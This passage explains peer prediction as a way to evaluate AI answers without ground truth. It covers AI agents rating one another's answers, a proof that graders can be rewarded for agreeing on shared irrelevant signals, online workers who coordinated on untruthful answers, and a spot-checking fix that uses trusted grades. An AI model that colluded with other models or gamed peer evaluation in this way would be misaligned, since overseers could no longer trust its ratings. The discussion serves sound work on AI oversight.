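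Some results with current methods are encouraging. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents rated one another's answers, and the ratings correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common human misconceptions. Their ratings of their own answers correlated at only 0.54. The agents evidently didn't share enough of the misconceptions to spoil the ranking, although they may have seen the questions in training.

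*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) identifies a more general weakness. Students who grade one another's essays can read them carefully or just glance at their length. If everyone grades by length, the grades agree perfectly, and nobody gains by reading more carefully. The paper proves that no method that uses only the graders' reports, without knowing in advance how those reports should be distributed, can guarantee the highest reward for honest, careful grading. Such a method can't distinguish the intended information from irrelevant information that all the graders share. Models trained on a supervisor's labels could likewise agree because they share the supervisor's misconception.

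People have exploited this weakness in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers paid by peer prediction soon coordinated on untruthful answers that earned them more. They were less truthful than workers who had no financial incentive to tell the truth.

Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted grader check a random share of the essays that students grade. Students earn a reward for matching the trusted grade on those essays and a fixed payment for the rest. This scheme makes honest grading each student's best choice, whatever the other students do. It also needs fewer trusted grades than combining the same checks with any of the peer prediction methods they examined.
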